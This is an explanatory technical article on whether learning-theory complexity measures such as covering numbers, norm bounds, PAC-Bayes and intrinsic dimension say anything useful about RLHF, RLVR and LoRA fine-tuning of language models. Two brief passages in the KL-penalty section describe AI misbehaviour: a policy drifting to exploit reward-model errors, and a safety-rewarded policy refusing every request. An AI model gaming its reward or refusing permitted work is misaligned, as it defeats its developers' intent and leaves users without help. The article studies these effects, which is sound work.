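# Do complexity measures from learning theory say anything about large language model post-training?

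## Post-training as a learning problem, and what a complexity measure claims

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data, feedback or computation it takes to learn from examples. Its main tool is the complexity measure, a number that summarizes how hard a learning problem is. Theorists use it to derive a guarantee that learning from a given number of examples will keep the error below a given level. Most of these measures are older than large language models. Post-training is all the training a language model undergoes after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant or a programming agent. Whether a complexity measure helps them do this depends on the measure and on exactly what its guarantee covers.

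### The stages of post-training

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues the pattern with the same question about Germany and Italy. To correct this with supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training as before, which makes each response more probable given its prompt. The training loss usually excludes the prompts. The number of examples varies widely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

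Writing an ideal response is slow, and for tone or harmlessness there may be no single right one. Comparing two responses is easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single score. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where r(x,y) is the score of response y to prompt x and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If one response scores 1 higher than the other, the judge prefers it with probability 73%, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%. Adding a constant to every score leaves these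 probabilities unchanged. Finally, the language model being trained writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a script extracts the final number from a solution to a mathematics problem, or runs unit tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rest of the training loop is much the same. The model generates several answers to each question, an update to the weights makes the correct answers more likely, and the process repeats. Tülu 3's training ended with a short RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. RLVR was the central part of training for DeepSeek R1, the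 open-weight reasoning model of 2025.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. The model generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model or checking program scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and the checker makes no mistakes, ten draws contain a correct solution 89% of the time. How well this works depends on how often the base model, the model before post-training, already produces good responses. Theorists call this property coverage.

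Developers combine these methods in different ways. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, observes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes a newer pattern in which a laboratory trains several specialist models, more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distils them into one. A theorem about a single stage does not necessarily apply to the whole sequence.

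### One prompt, one response, one reward

The reinforcement-learning stages share a formalism that learning theorists call a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. A prompt x is drawn from some distribution, independently of earlier prompts and responses. The language model acts as a policy π, which assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). It produces one response and receives a reward r(x,y). Choosing a response is like pulling one lever for each prompt, and the learner observes only that lever's reward. A response may run to thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), but the formalism treats it as a single action with a single reward. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formalism, with demonstrations of good actions in place of rewards.

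The bandit simplification suits a model that answers a question once. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe their version as capturing reinforcement learning for one-shot reasoning. A bandit doesn't model an agent that edits files and reads error messages, because that agent's actions change what it sees next. Even when the model answers only once, no learner can try every response, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of length 100. Every useful guarantee therefore has to assume some structure in the reward or some prior knowledge in the base model.

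Maximizing expected reward alone is risky, because the reward model is only an estimate and the policy can drift to responses that exploit its errors. Even a well-measured reward can be too narrow: Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, remark that the policy with the highest safety reward tends to refuse every request. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, which the literature also calls the reference policy and which in RLHF is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is

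J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same draws, of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

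π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. We can verify the formula by combining the reward and the penalty under one expectation, which turns the objective for each prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*. Any other policy therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*, averaged over prompts.

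As an example of the formula, suppose the base model gives an evasive answer with probability 0.70, a half-right answer with probability 0.25 and a correct one with probability 0.05, and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, and dividing these products by their sum, 1.749, gives the new probabilities.

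| Response | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0 | 0.70 | 0.561 | 0.400 | 0.0006 |
| Half-right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.330 | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.967 |
| Expected reward | | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.406 | 0.983 |

The optimal policy's probability for a response is proportional to the base model's probability, so a response the base model never produces stays at zero whatever its reward. Rare responses are affected almost as much. Suppose the correct answer had a base probability of one in a million, with the missing probability going to the evasive one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then give the half-right answer 98% of the time and the correct one 0.06% of the time. This result comes from optimizing the developer's objective exactly, not from a defect in the training algorithm.

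Solving the formula for the reward gives β log(π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to the RLHF pipeline, uses this cancellation to fit the policy directly to the annotators' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### The price of choosing among many models

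Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate models, such as checkpoints from several training runs, and wants to know how well each would do on future prompts. It runs them all on the same n prompts, not used in training, and records an average loss between 0 and 1 for each. For one model chosen in advance, the chance that the measured loss understates the true loss by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. This bound doesn't cover a model chosen because it had the lowest measured loss, since the lowest of 1,000 losses is partly luck.

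The union bound handles this bluntly. The chance that at least one score misleads by ε is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is |H| · exp(−2nε²) for a class H of |H| models. Set this sum equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solve for ε. The result, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves in two lines, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in the class at once:

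true loss ≤ measured loss + √((log|H| + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With |H| = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the natural logarithms are 6.9 and 3.0, and the gap is at most 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The bound would be 1.2 points for a single model and 2.9 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of models enters the formula only through its logarithm. This is a realistic use of the formula, since Lambert reports that teams often sweep over learning rates and keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score.

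The bound on the gap reaches 1, and is therefore uninformative, once log|H| is close to 2n. For 10,000 prompts, that happens when it takes about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, to distinguish the members of H. This is a problem when H has to contain every model that training could have produced, because the weights of a language model fill gigabytes. Zhao (2026) notes more generally, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that bounds of this family can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

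Much of the later theory consists of attempts to replace log|H| with something smaller. A covering number counts one representative for each cluster of nearly identical functions. Description length starts from a refinement in the same textbook, which divides the failure probability unequally among the models. If model h gets a share w(h), the term log|H| becomes log(1/w(h)) for that model, so a larger share makes the term smaller. The shares must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, but a developer already knows the base model by then and can give the large shares to models close to it.

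*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of responses someone must score from the number the model must generate. An algorithm can need few of one and very many of the other. The eluder dimension, which tracks how long a learner can keep encountering outcomes it could not predict, relates to the number of scored responses, while coverage relates mainly to the number generated. Although both are called complexity, it is therefore a mistake to compare an eluder dimension with a covering number as though both measured the difficulty of the task.

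### Two assumptions to watch

Realizability is the assumption that the class being searched contains the true function. The bound above doesn't need this assumption, because it limits the gap between measured and true loss even if all thousand models are bad. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) restates a classical result that any model that makes no mistakes on the sample has a true error of at most (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n. With the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.1 percentage points instead of 2.2. Realizability guarantees that the class contains such a model.

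In post-training the assumption takes stronger forms. Foster and colleagues assume that the optimal policy π* belongs to the class of policies under search. Xiong and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, with only the weights left to learn. For a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, those features would be the numbers in the network's final representation, of which Liu and colleagues list 4,096. Human judgement of a response would have to be an exact linear function of them. Liu and colleagues also stress that annotators' judgements are noisy and differ from person to person, which makes it doubtful that a single true reward exists. Xiong and colleagues say their analysis extends to richer classes of reward function, but the true reward must still have some simple structure.

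An upper bound of the kind derived above also holds for every distribution of prompts and every member of the class, including members that no training run would produce. In the textbook's extreme case, there are 2n possible inputs with random labels, and H contains all 2^(2n) ways of labelling them. A learner that fits n examples perfectly still errs on at least a quarter of future inputs, because at least half are new and it can only guess on those. The formula puts the gap above 0.8. That is too pessimistic even here, but some pessimism is right, since the class is full of memorizers. However, the formula gives the same number for a sensible learner that searches the same class. Lower bounds have the opposite weakness, since a proof that some constructed bandit defeats a method does not establish that mathematics problems or chat prompts resemble that bandit.

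### Three tests for a complexity measure

A guarantee is vacuous if it is no better than what one knows without it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the usual example, an upper bound on classification error that exceeds 100%. The threshold for vacuousness depends on the quantity being bounded. For the error of a reward model that picks the better of two responses, it is 50%, the error rate of random guessing. For a count of samples, it is the number needed to try every response. Most published bounds for neural networks are vacuous. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) write in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that no expert would be surprised to find such a bound vacuous when computed.

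Defenders of such bounds reply that they are meant to show what makes learning easier or harder, not to give accurate numbers. A measure is qualitatively predictive if it ranks models, methods or datasets correctly even when its values are far too large. Dziugaite and colleagues tested this defence with image classifiers. They trained networks of varying width, depth, learning rate and training-set size, and computed 24 measures for each. They then checked, across more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, whether each measure moved in the same direction as the generalization gap (the difference between test and training error). Some measures did well on average, but each of the 24 got the direction wrong every time under at least one kind of change, so none beat chance in the worst case. Most reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all had trouble with width and depth.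 A measure can therefore be reliable for one decision and unreliable for another, which an average over all decisions hides.

A measure is misleading if a designer who follows it ends up with a worse system than one who ignores it. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show how easily that could happen. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, a well-regarded measure built from the sizes of the weights. When they lowered the learning rate of the Adam optimizer from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm rose from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while the test error barely moved. Anyone using path norm to choose a learning rate would have greatly overestimated how much the choice mattered. These are small vision models, so the result does not rule out any measure for language models, but it does show that an audit has to vary training settings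 such as the learning rate.

A designer would usually judge a complexity measure against a plain held-out evaluation, which is easy to run and accurate. The measure therefore has to help where that evaluation cannot, for instance before anyone has collected the feedback. Even a tight bound may not do this. Zhang and Louis find that the tightest existing bounds, which rely on compressing the network, are fragile too. Another bound in their study is non-vacuous and correctly ranks three datasets by difficulty, but it ignores the training procedure, so it can't help a designer choose an optimizer.

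## Covering numbers and parameter counts for transformers

The union bound needs a finite class, but a class of neural networks with real-valued weights is infinite. Many of these networks are nearly identical. If two reward models give every response almost the same score, testing one also tests the other, so a bound can count them once.

A set of functions is an ε-cover of a class F if every function in F has a partner in the set whose output differs from its own by at most ε on every input. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such set. A cover leads to a guarantee for the whole infinite class in three steps:

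1. Apply the union bound to the N(ε) members of the cover. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true and measured loss is at most √((log N(ε) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)) for all of them at once.
2. Take any function f in F and its partner in the cover. If the loss changes by at most L times the change in output, the true losses of the two differ by at most Lε, and so do their measured losses.
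3. Add these differences to the partner's gap, which gives, for every f in F,

gap ≤ 2Lε + √((log N(ε) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A smaller ε shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

For example, a reward model might keep the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA frozen and train only the last layer, a weighted sum of 4,096 features. Suppose the feature vectors of two competing responses differ by a vector of length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most 10. The loss is the probability that the model assigns to the response the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry curve σ has a slope of at most 1/4, so L = 1/4. By a standard result, at most (1 + 20/ε)^d points are needed to cover a ball of radius 10 in d dimensions to within ε. At ε = 0.1, the logarithm of this number is 4,096 × log 201, or about 21,700. With 33,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's reward-model data, the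 bound on the gap is 0.05 + 0.57 = 0.62. Random guessing has a loss of 0.5, so the bound is vacuous, and no other choice of ε improves it noticeably.

### Counting every weight

Training all the weights makes the count far larger. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 456,285 mathematics questions. At 16 bits per weight, there are 2^(64 billion) possible models. This class is finite, so the calculation needs no cover, and log|H| is 64 billion × 0.693, or about 44 billion. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives a bound of about 220 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 2 trillion questions.

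Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, the bound would still be 55. With this many questions, it falls below 1 only if about 1.3 million bits, or 165 kilobytes, are enough to specify the trained model.

### Replacing the count by norms

Parameter counting treats all weights alike, even those that barely matter. Norm-based covers use the sizes of the weights instead. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, explain that a parameter-counting bound has the size of the weights inside the logarithm and their number outside, while a norm-based bound has the number inside and the size outside.

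An argument known as Maurey's sparsification lemma shows how this is possible. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of a d × k matrix add up to at most B. The matrix is then a weighted average of very simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of B or −B, and the zero matrix. Draw q of these at random according to their weights and average the draws. The result misses the original by about B/√q, so (B/ε)² draws are enough for accuracy ε on inputs of length at most 1. Each draw has 2dk + 1 possible outcomes, and therefore

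log N(ε) ≤ (B/ε)² · log(2dk + 1).

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the logarithm on the right is only 17, while the matrix has 16.8 million entries. Whether the bound is smaller than a count of 16-bit weights depends on B. If the entries average 0.01 in absolute value, B is about 168,000, and at ε = 0.1 the bound is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the 16-bit count. But a developer who fine-tunes a known base model needs to cover only the change in the weights. If the entries change by 0.00001 on average, B is 168 and the bound is 49 million, compared with 186 million from the 16-bit count.

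Norms can also enter through the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. Label each of the n training inputs +1 or −1 by a coin flip, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with these labels, and average the agreement over many sets of flips:

R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the i-th coin flip. The gap is at most 2L · R_n(F) plus a small term for δ. Covering numbers give upper bounds on R_n(F), and for simple classes theorists can calculate a bound directly. For the last-layer reward model above, R_n(F) is at most 10/√n = 0.055, whatever the number of features. The bound on the gap falls from 0.62 to 0.034. So a norm-based measure can give a usable number when training touches only the last layer of a frozen network.

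Greater depth makes this much harder. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, cover a network layer by layer. An approximation error in one layer passes through all later layers, and each can magnify it by up to its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix lengthens a vector. Their bound for a classifier has the form

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + O(‖X‖ · R / (γn)) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n)),

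up to logarithmic factors. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of a wrong one. ‖X‖ measures the total size of the inputs and grows like √n, so the middle term shrinks like 1/√n if R stays fixed. For common activation functions, the spectral complexity R is

R = (s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and bᵢ is its distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance. Dividing the margin by R is essential, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing a single prediction.

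The network's width enters only through a logarithm. In post-training the natural reference is the base model, so a layer that fine-tuning does not change adds nothing to the sum, but its spectral norm stays in the product. If 30 layers can each stretch a vector by a factor of 2, the product is about a billion, even when the fine-tuning update is tiny.

### Attention and the length of the context

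In a transformer, the output at one position depends on all T tokens of the context, and a careless proof adds up errors over all of them. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, avoid this by using a property of softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. If no score changes by more than a small amount, the weighted average changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, however many tokens there are. Their log-covering number for L layers is of order

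C^O(L) · d² · B² · log(nT) / ε²,

where C limits the spectral norms, d is the width of the token representations and B collects other norm limits. The exponential growth with depth disappears if no spectral norm exceeds 1. In an experiment, a transformer had to discover which three of T random bits determined a label. The number of examples it needed grew more slowly than T, as the theory predicts. In sample runs with T = 400, it overfitted 100 examples but learned the rule from 200.

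Trauger and Tewari remove T from the bound. Their covers approximate each weight matrix itself, so they work for any number of tokens. They trained a one-layer transformer on 300 sequences of between 20 and 200 symbols and found no trend in the generalization gap as the sequences grew longer. The improvement is small, though, because with 456,285 prompts, increasing T from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises √log(nT) by only 11%.

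| Bound | Dependence on width | Dependence on depth | Dependence on context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | logarithmic, given the norms | product of spectral norms | none (not a transformer) |
| Edelman and colleagues | proportional | exponential unless spectral norms are at most 1 | √log T |
| Trauger and Tewari | logarithmic, given the norms | exponential | none |

Later work has mostly improved the dependence on n. *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (Truong, 2024) removes a factor of log n for single-layer transformers and accounts for the rank of the weight matrices. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk, the loss beyond that of the best available model, by a multiple of log N(ε)/n plus an approximation term. The first term falls faster with n than a square-root bound does, but this only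 helps once n exceeds log N(ε). For the 4-billion-parameter model, log N(ε)/n is about 97,000, which is worse than the 220 from the square-root bound.

### Bounds for low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune with fewer trainable parameters. It freezes a d × d weight matrix and learns a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction has 131,072 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

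*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) bounds the excess risk by a constant times rd · log n/n, assuming that the ideal correction also has rank at most r. It also proves that no method can beat order rd/n on every such problem. For a version of LoRA with random factors, *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) derives a generalization gap of order √(r/n), with a matching lower bound. With r = 16, d = 4,096, n = 456,285 and all unspecified factors set to 1, rd · log n/n is 1.9 and √(r/n) is 0.006. The two results bound different quantities, but the difference between these values shows how much the bounds depend on the factors that order notation omits.

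Norms cause a similar problem. The bound in *BaRA* (2026), a method that adapts the rank during training, contains a product of five norm limits. If each limit is twice as large as necessary, the product is 32 times too large. The bound in *BQ-LoRA* (2026) is closer to something a developer could compute. Its adapters consist of plus and minus signs multiplied by one scale per layer, so a developer can calculate the norm limit from that scale after training. However, the theorem covers only one output of a single linear layer, and a language model has many layers in sequence.

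Zhu and colleagues did evaluate a bound on a real model, but it depends on the number of bits needed to store the adapter, not on norms. With ordinary LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, the bound was vacuous at every numerical precision they tried, even at rank 1. They needed much stronger compression to get non-vacuous bounds.

### Random labels and growing norms

Doubts about this approach go back to an experiment with image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabeled CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.8% on test images, which is chance level. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and scored 86% on test images. On ImageNet, a network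 fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum of 1, so the resulting bound is vacuous. More generally, a measure that depends only on the architecture and the images has the same value for true and random labels. A bound based on it must allow for the 90-point gap with random labels, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that assuming training effectively searches a much smaller class does not solve this problem, because a small class could not have fitted the random labels and the training error would have been high.

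The argument does not apply to measures that depend on the trained weights. Bartlett and colleagues trained another image network, AlexNet, on both versions of CIFAR-10. Its normalized margins correctly indicated that the random labels were harder, and also that handwritten digits were easier than photographs. Norm-based bounds thus seemed to increase with difficulty, as they should, even if their values were too large.

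Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a case where the bounds also moved in the wrong direction, rising with more data while the test error fell. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). But the weights moved farther from their starting point and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, so the bounds rose like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bound rose by a factor of 4.8.

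Their theoretical result concerns uniform convergence, the requirement that measured and true loss be close for every member of a class at once. They constructed problems in which every network that training produces has a true error of at most a small ε. Even if the class contains only these good networks, the best possible two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. This requires that, for a typical training set, some other good network gets almost every example wrong. No complexity measure can give a smaller bound of this kind. But the examples do not include training with explicit regularization, so they do not settle what happens in RLHF with a KL penalty.

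Correlation studies give a more mixed picture. Most of the measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested correctly predicted the effect of additional data. Different training settings may explain the contrast with Nagarajan and Kolter's bounds, which also behaved better with larger batches. High correlations also need care. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.986 between test error and a measure of how errors line up with the data. But the measure uses the network's errors on the ImageNet validation set, so a close match is not surprising.

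The same authors divide the input space into 200 regions instead of measuring the complexity of the model class. This gives non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers. But the amount added to the training error depends only on how the images fall into the regions. With randomly placed regions, it is 36.7 percentage points for all 30 networks, so the bound ranks them by training error alone. A large vision transformer (ViT L 16 V1) gets a better bound than RegNet Y 128GF (40% versus 42%), although its test error is higher (20% versus 12%).

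### A large class with a preference for simple functions

A very large class of models can still generalize well if the bound divides the failure probability unequally among them, so that each model h receives a share w(h) and a penalty of log(1/w(h)). If models with longer descriptions get smaller shares, the class still contains every memorizer, but memorizers receive a large penalty.

This accounts for the random-label experiment. Random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits of information. Given the images, a network that reproduces those labels almost certainly has a description at least that long, so the bound on its generalization gap exceeds 1. A large bound is appropriate here because the true gap is 0.9. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description and therefore a smaller bound. The experiment rules out explaining generalization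 by a small class of functions, but a soft preference for simple functions could still explain it.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies the idea to prompts for a hate-speech classifier built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The set of possible prompts is vast, but the penalty for "Is this hate speech?" is only 17.4, because the language model that assigned the shares gave it a log-probability of −17.4. With 160 labelled comments, the bound on its error was 0.47 and its test error was 0.11. A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, had a log-probability of −83. Its bound was vacuous, and would have been just below 1 with the same number of comments, but its test error was only 0.14. The bounds ranked the two prompts correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference in their errors.

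Bounds weighted by a soft preference belong to the PAC-Bayes family, and PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in the problems Nagarajan and Kolter constructed. Whether a particular fine-tuned model has a description short enough to give a useful bound has to be measured.

### Log-covering numbers in the theory of RLHF

Theorists of RLHF usually state their bounds in terms of a covering number without computing it. They typically assume that the true reward belongs to a class F and fit a reward model to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. The average squared error of the model's predicted preference probabilities is then of order (log N(ε) + log(1/δ))/n, where N(ε) is the covering number at a suitably small scale ε. The covering number also appears in the resulting guarantees for the policy, including the regret bounds that contain an eluder dimension.

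For the last-layer reward model with 33,000 comparisons, log N/n is 0.66 even at the coarse scale of 0.1, whereas always predicting 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25. For a reward model with 4 billion trainable 16-bit weights, the ratio is about 1.3 million. A developer therefore cannot use these guarantees to decide how many comparisons to collect. The guarantees can still help compare two algorithms that search the same class, provided log N enters both guarantees in the same way, because the unknown factor then cancels.

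## The effective size of a fine-tuning update and the bounds built on it

A bound that counts all 4 billion weights covers every possible change to the base model, but fine-tuning seems to need very few of these changes. Researchers measure how few by training only a small set of numbers and checking how much of the improvement remains.

### Training in a small subspace

The intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task is the smallest number of free parameters with which training reaches nearly its full performance. To find it, researchers freeze the base model's D weights θ₀ and write the trained weights as

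θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and k columns, and v contains the k numbers that training may change. Nearly all the weights still move, but only along k random directions. Repeating the training with larger values of k shows where performance levels off. The usual threshold is 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). With 200 free parameters, RoBERTa reached 90% of its full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger pretrained models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead trains randomly chosen parameters and measures how much of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning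 they close. Between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can't be this small. Even at rank 1, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, therefore introduce TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix W by

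ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and describe the r directions that W stretches most (r = 2 in the main experiments). The Pᵢ are fixed random r × r matrices, so training changes only the u numbers v₁, …, v_u. Several weight matrices can share these numbers, and if all of them do, the whole update has u parameters, where u can be 1.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions.

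| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

How impressive this is depends on how the untrained model is evaluated. In another comparison, the same Qwen model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 parameters on a harder problem set raises this to 91.8%, and full fine-tuning gives 91.7%. The figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier paper. By the 90% rule, the intrinsic dimension would be zero, because the untrained model already passes the threshold. Harder tests left more room for improvement. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13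 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

The result also depends on the base model. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, such as by making its solutions longer. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on both the base model and the task, and a low value does not mean that the task is easy to learn from scratch.

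### How many bits the training signal carries

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the small amount of information in its training signal. If a model writes k responses to a prompt and each receives a reward of 0 or 1, the rewards carry at most k bits. A written solution carries information in every token, and supervised fine-tuning has to fit all of it, including wording that has nothing to do with correctness.

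Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes this argument more precise for policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. The update from one response is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the response more likely. The number, called the advantage, is the reward minus an average. Only the advantage depends on the reward function, so the update can't carry more information about that function than the advantage does. For a binary reward, this is at most 1 bit per response.

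In the company's experiments, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each provided at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per response. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters has more than enough capacity for this, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. By the same count, the 5.3 million responses used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Supervised data provide roughly one bit per token, and on large supervised datasets low-rank adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning once they ran out of capacity.

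One bit per response is an upper limit. Each reward carries 1 bit if the model solves the problem half the time, an average of 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, and no information if it never succeeds. Thinking Machines Lab also restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that learned to predict its environment could extract more information from each attempt.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and nothing learned from one helps with another. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 504. Low-rank adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity, though,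 because adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers at nearly the same count.

Tan and colleagues then trained identical adapters to add three-digit numbers, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapters stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as the GRPO adapters did. They also stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets planted in the training answers. The GRPO adapters stored none of these bits, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret during training and so received no reward for it. This result supports the bit-counting argument more directly than benchmark scores do.

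### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

A small update can produce a large improvement if it brings out an ability the base model already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure to distinguish this case from teaching the model a new ability. The measure is based on data compression. An answer to which a model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so answers the model predicts well take fewer bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same base model, training algorithm and questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer with the current model and sends it, both train their models on it, and they repeat this for each remaining answer. At the end, the receiver has all the answers and the same trained model as the sender.

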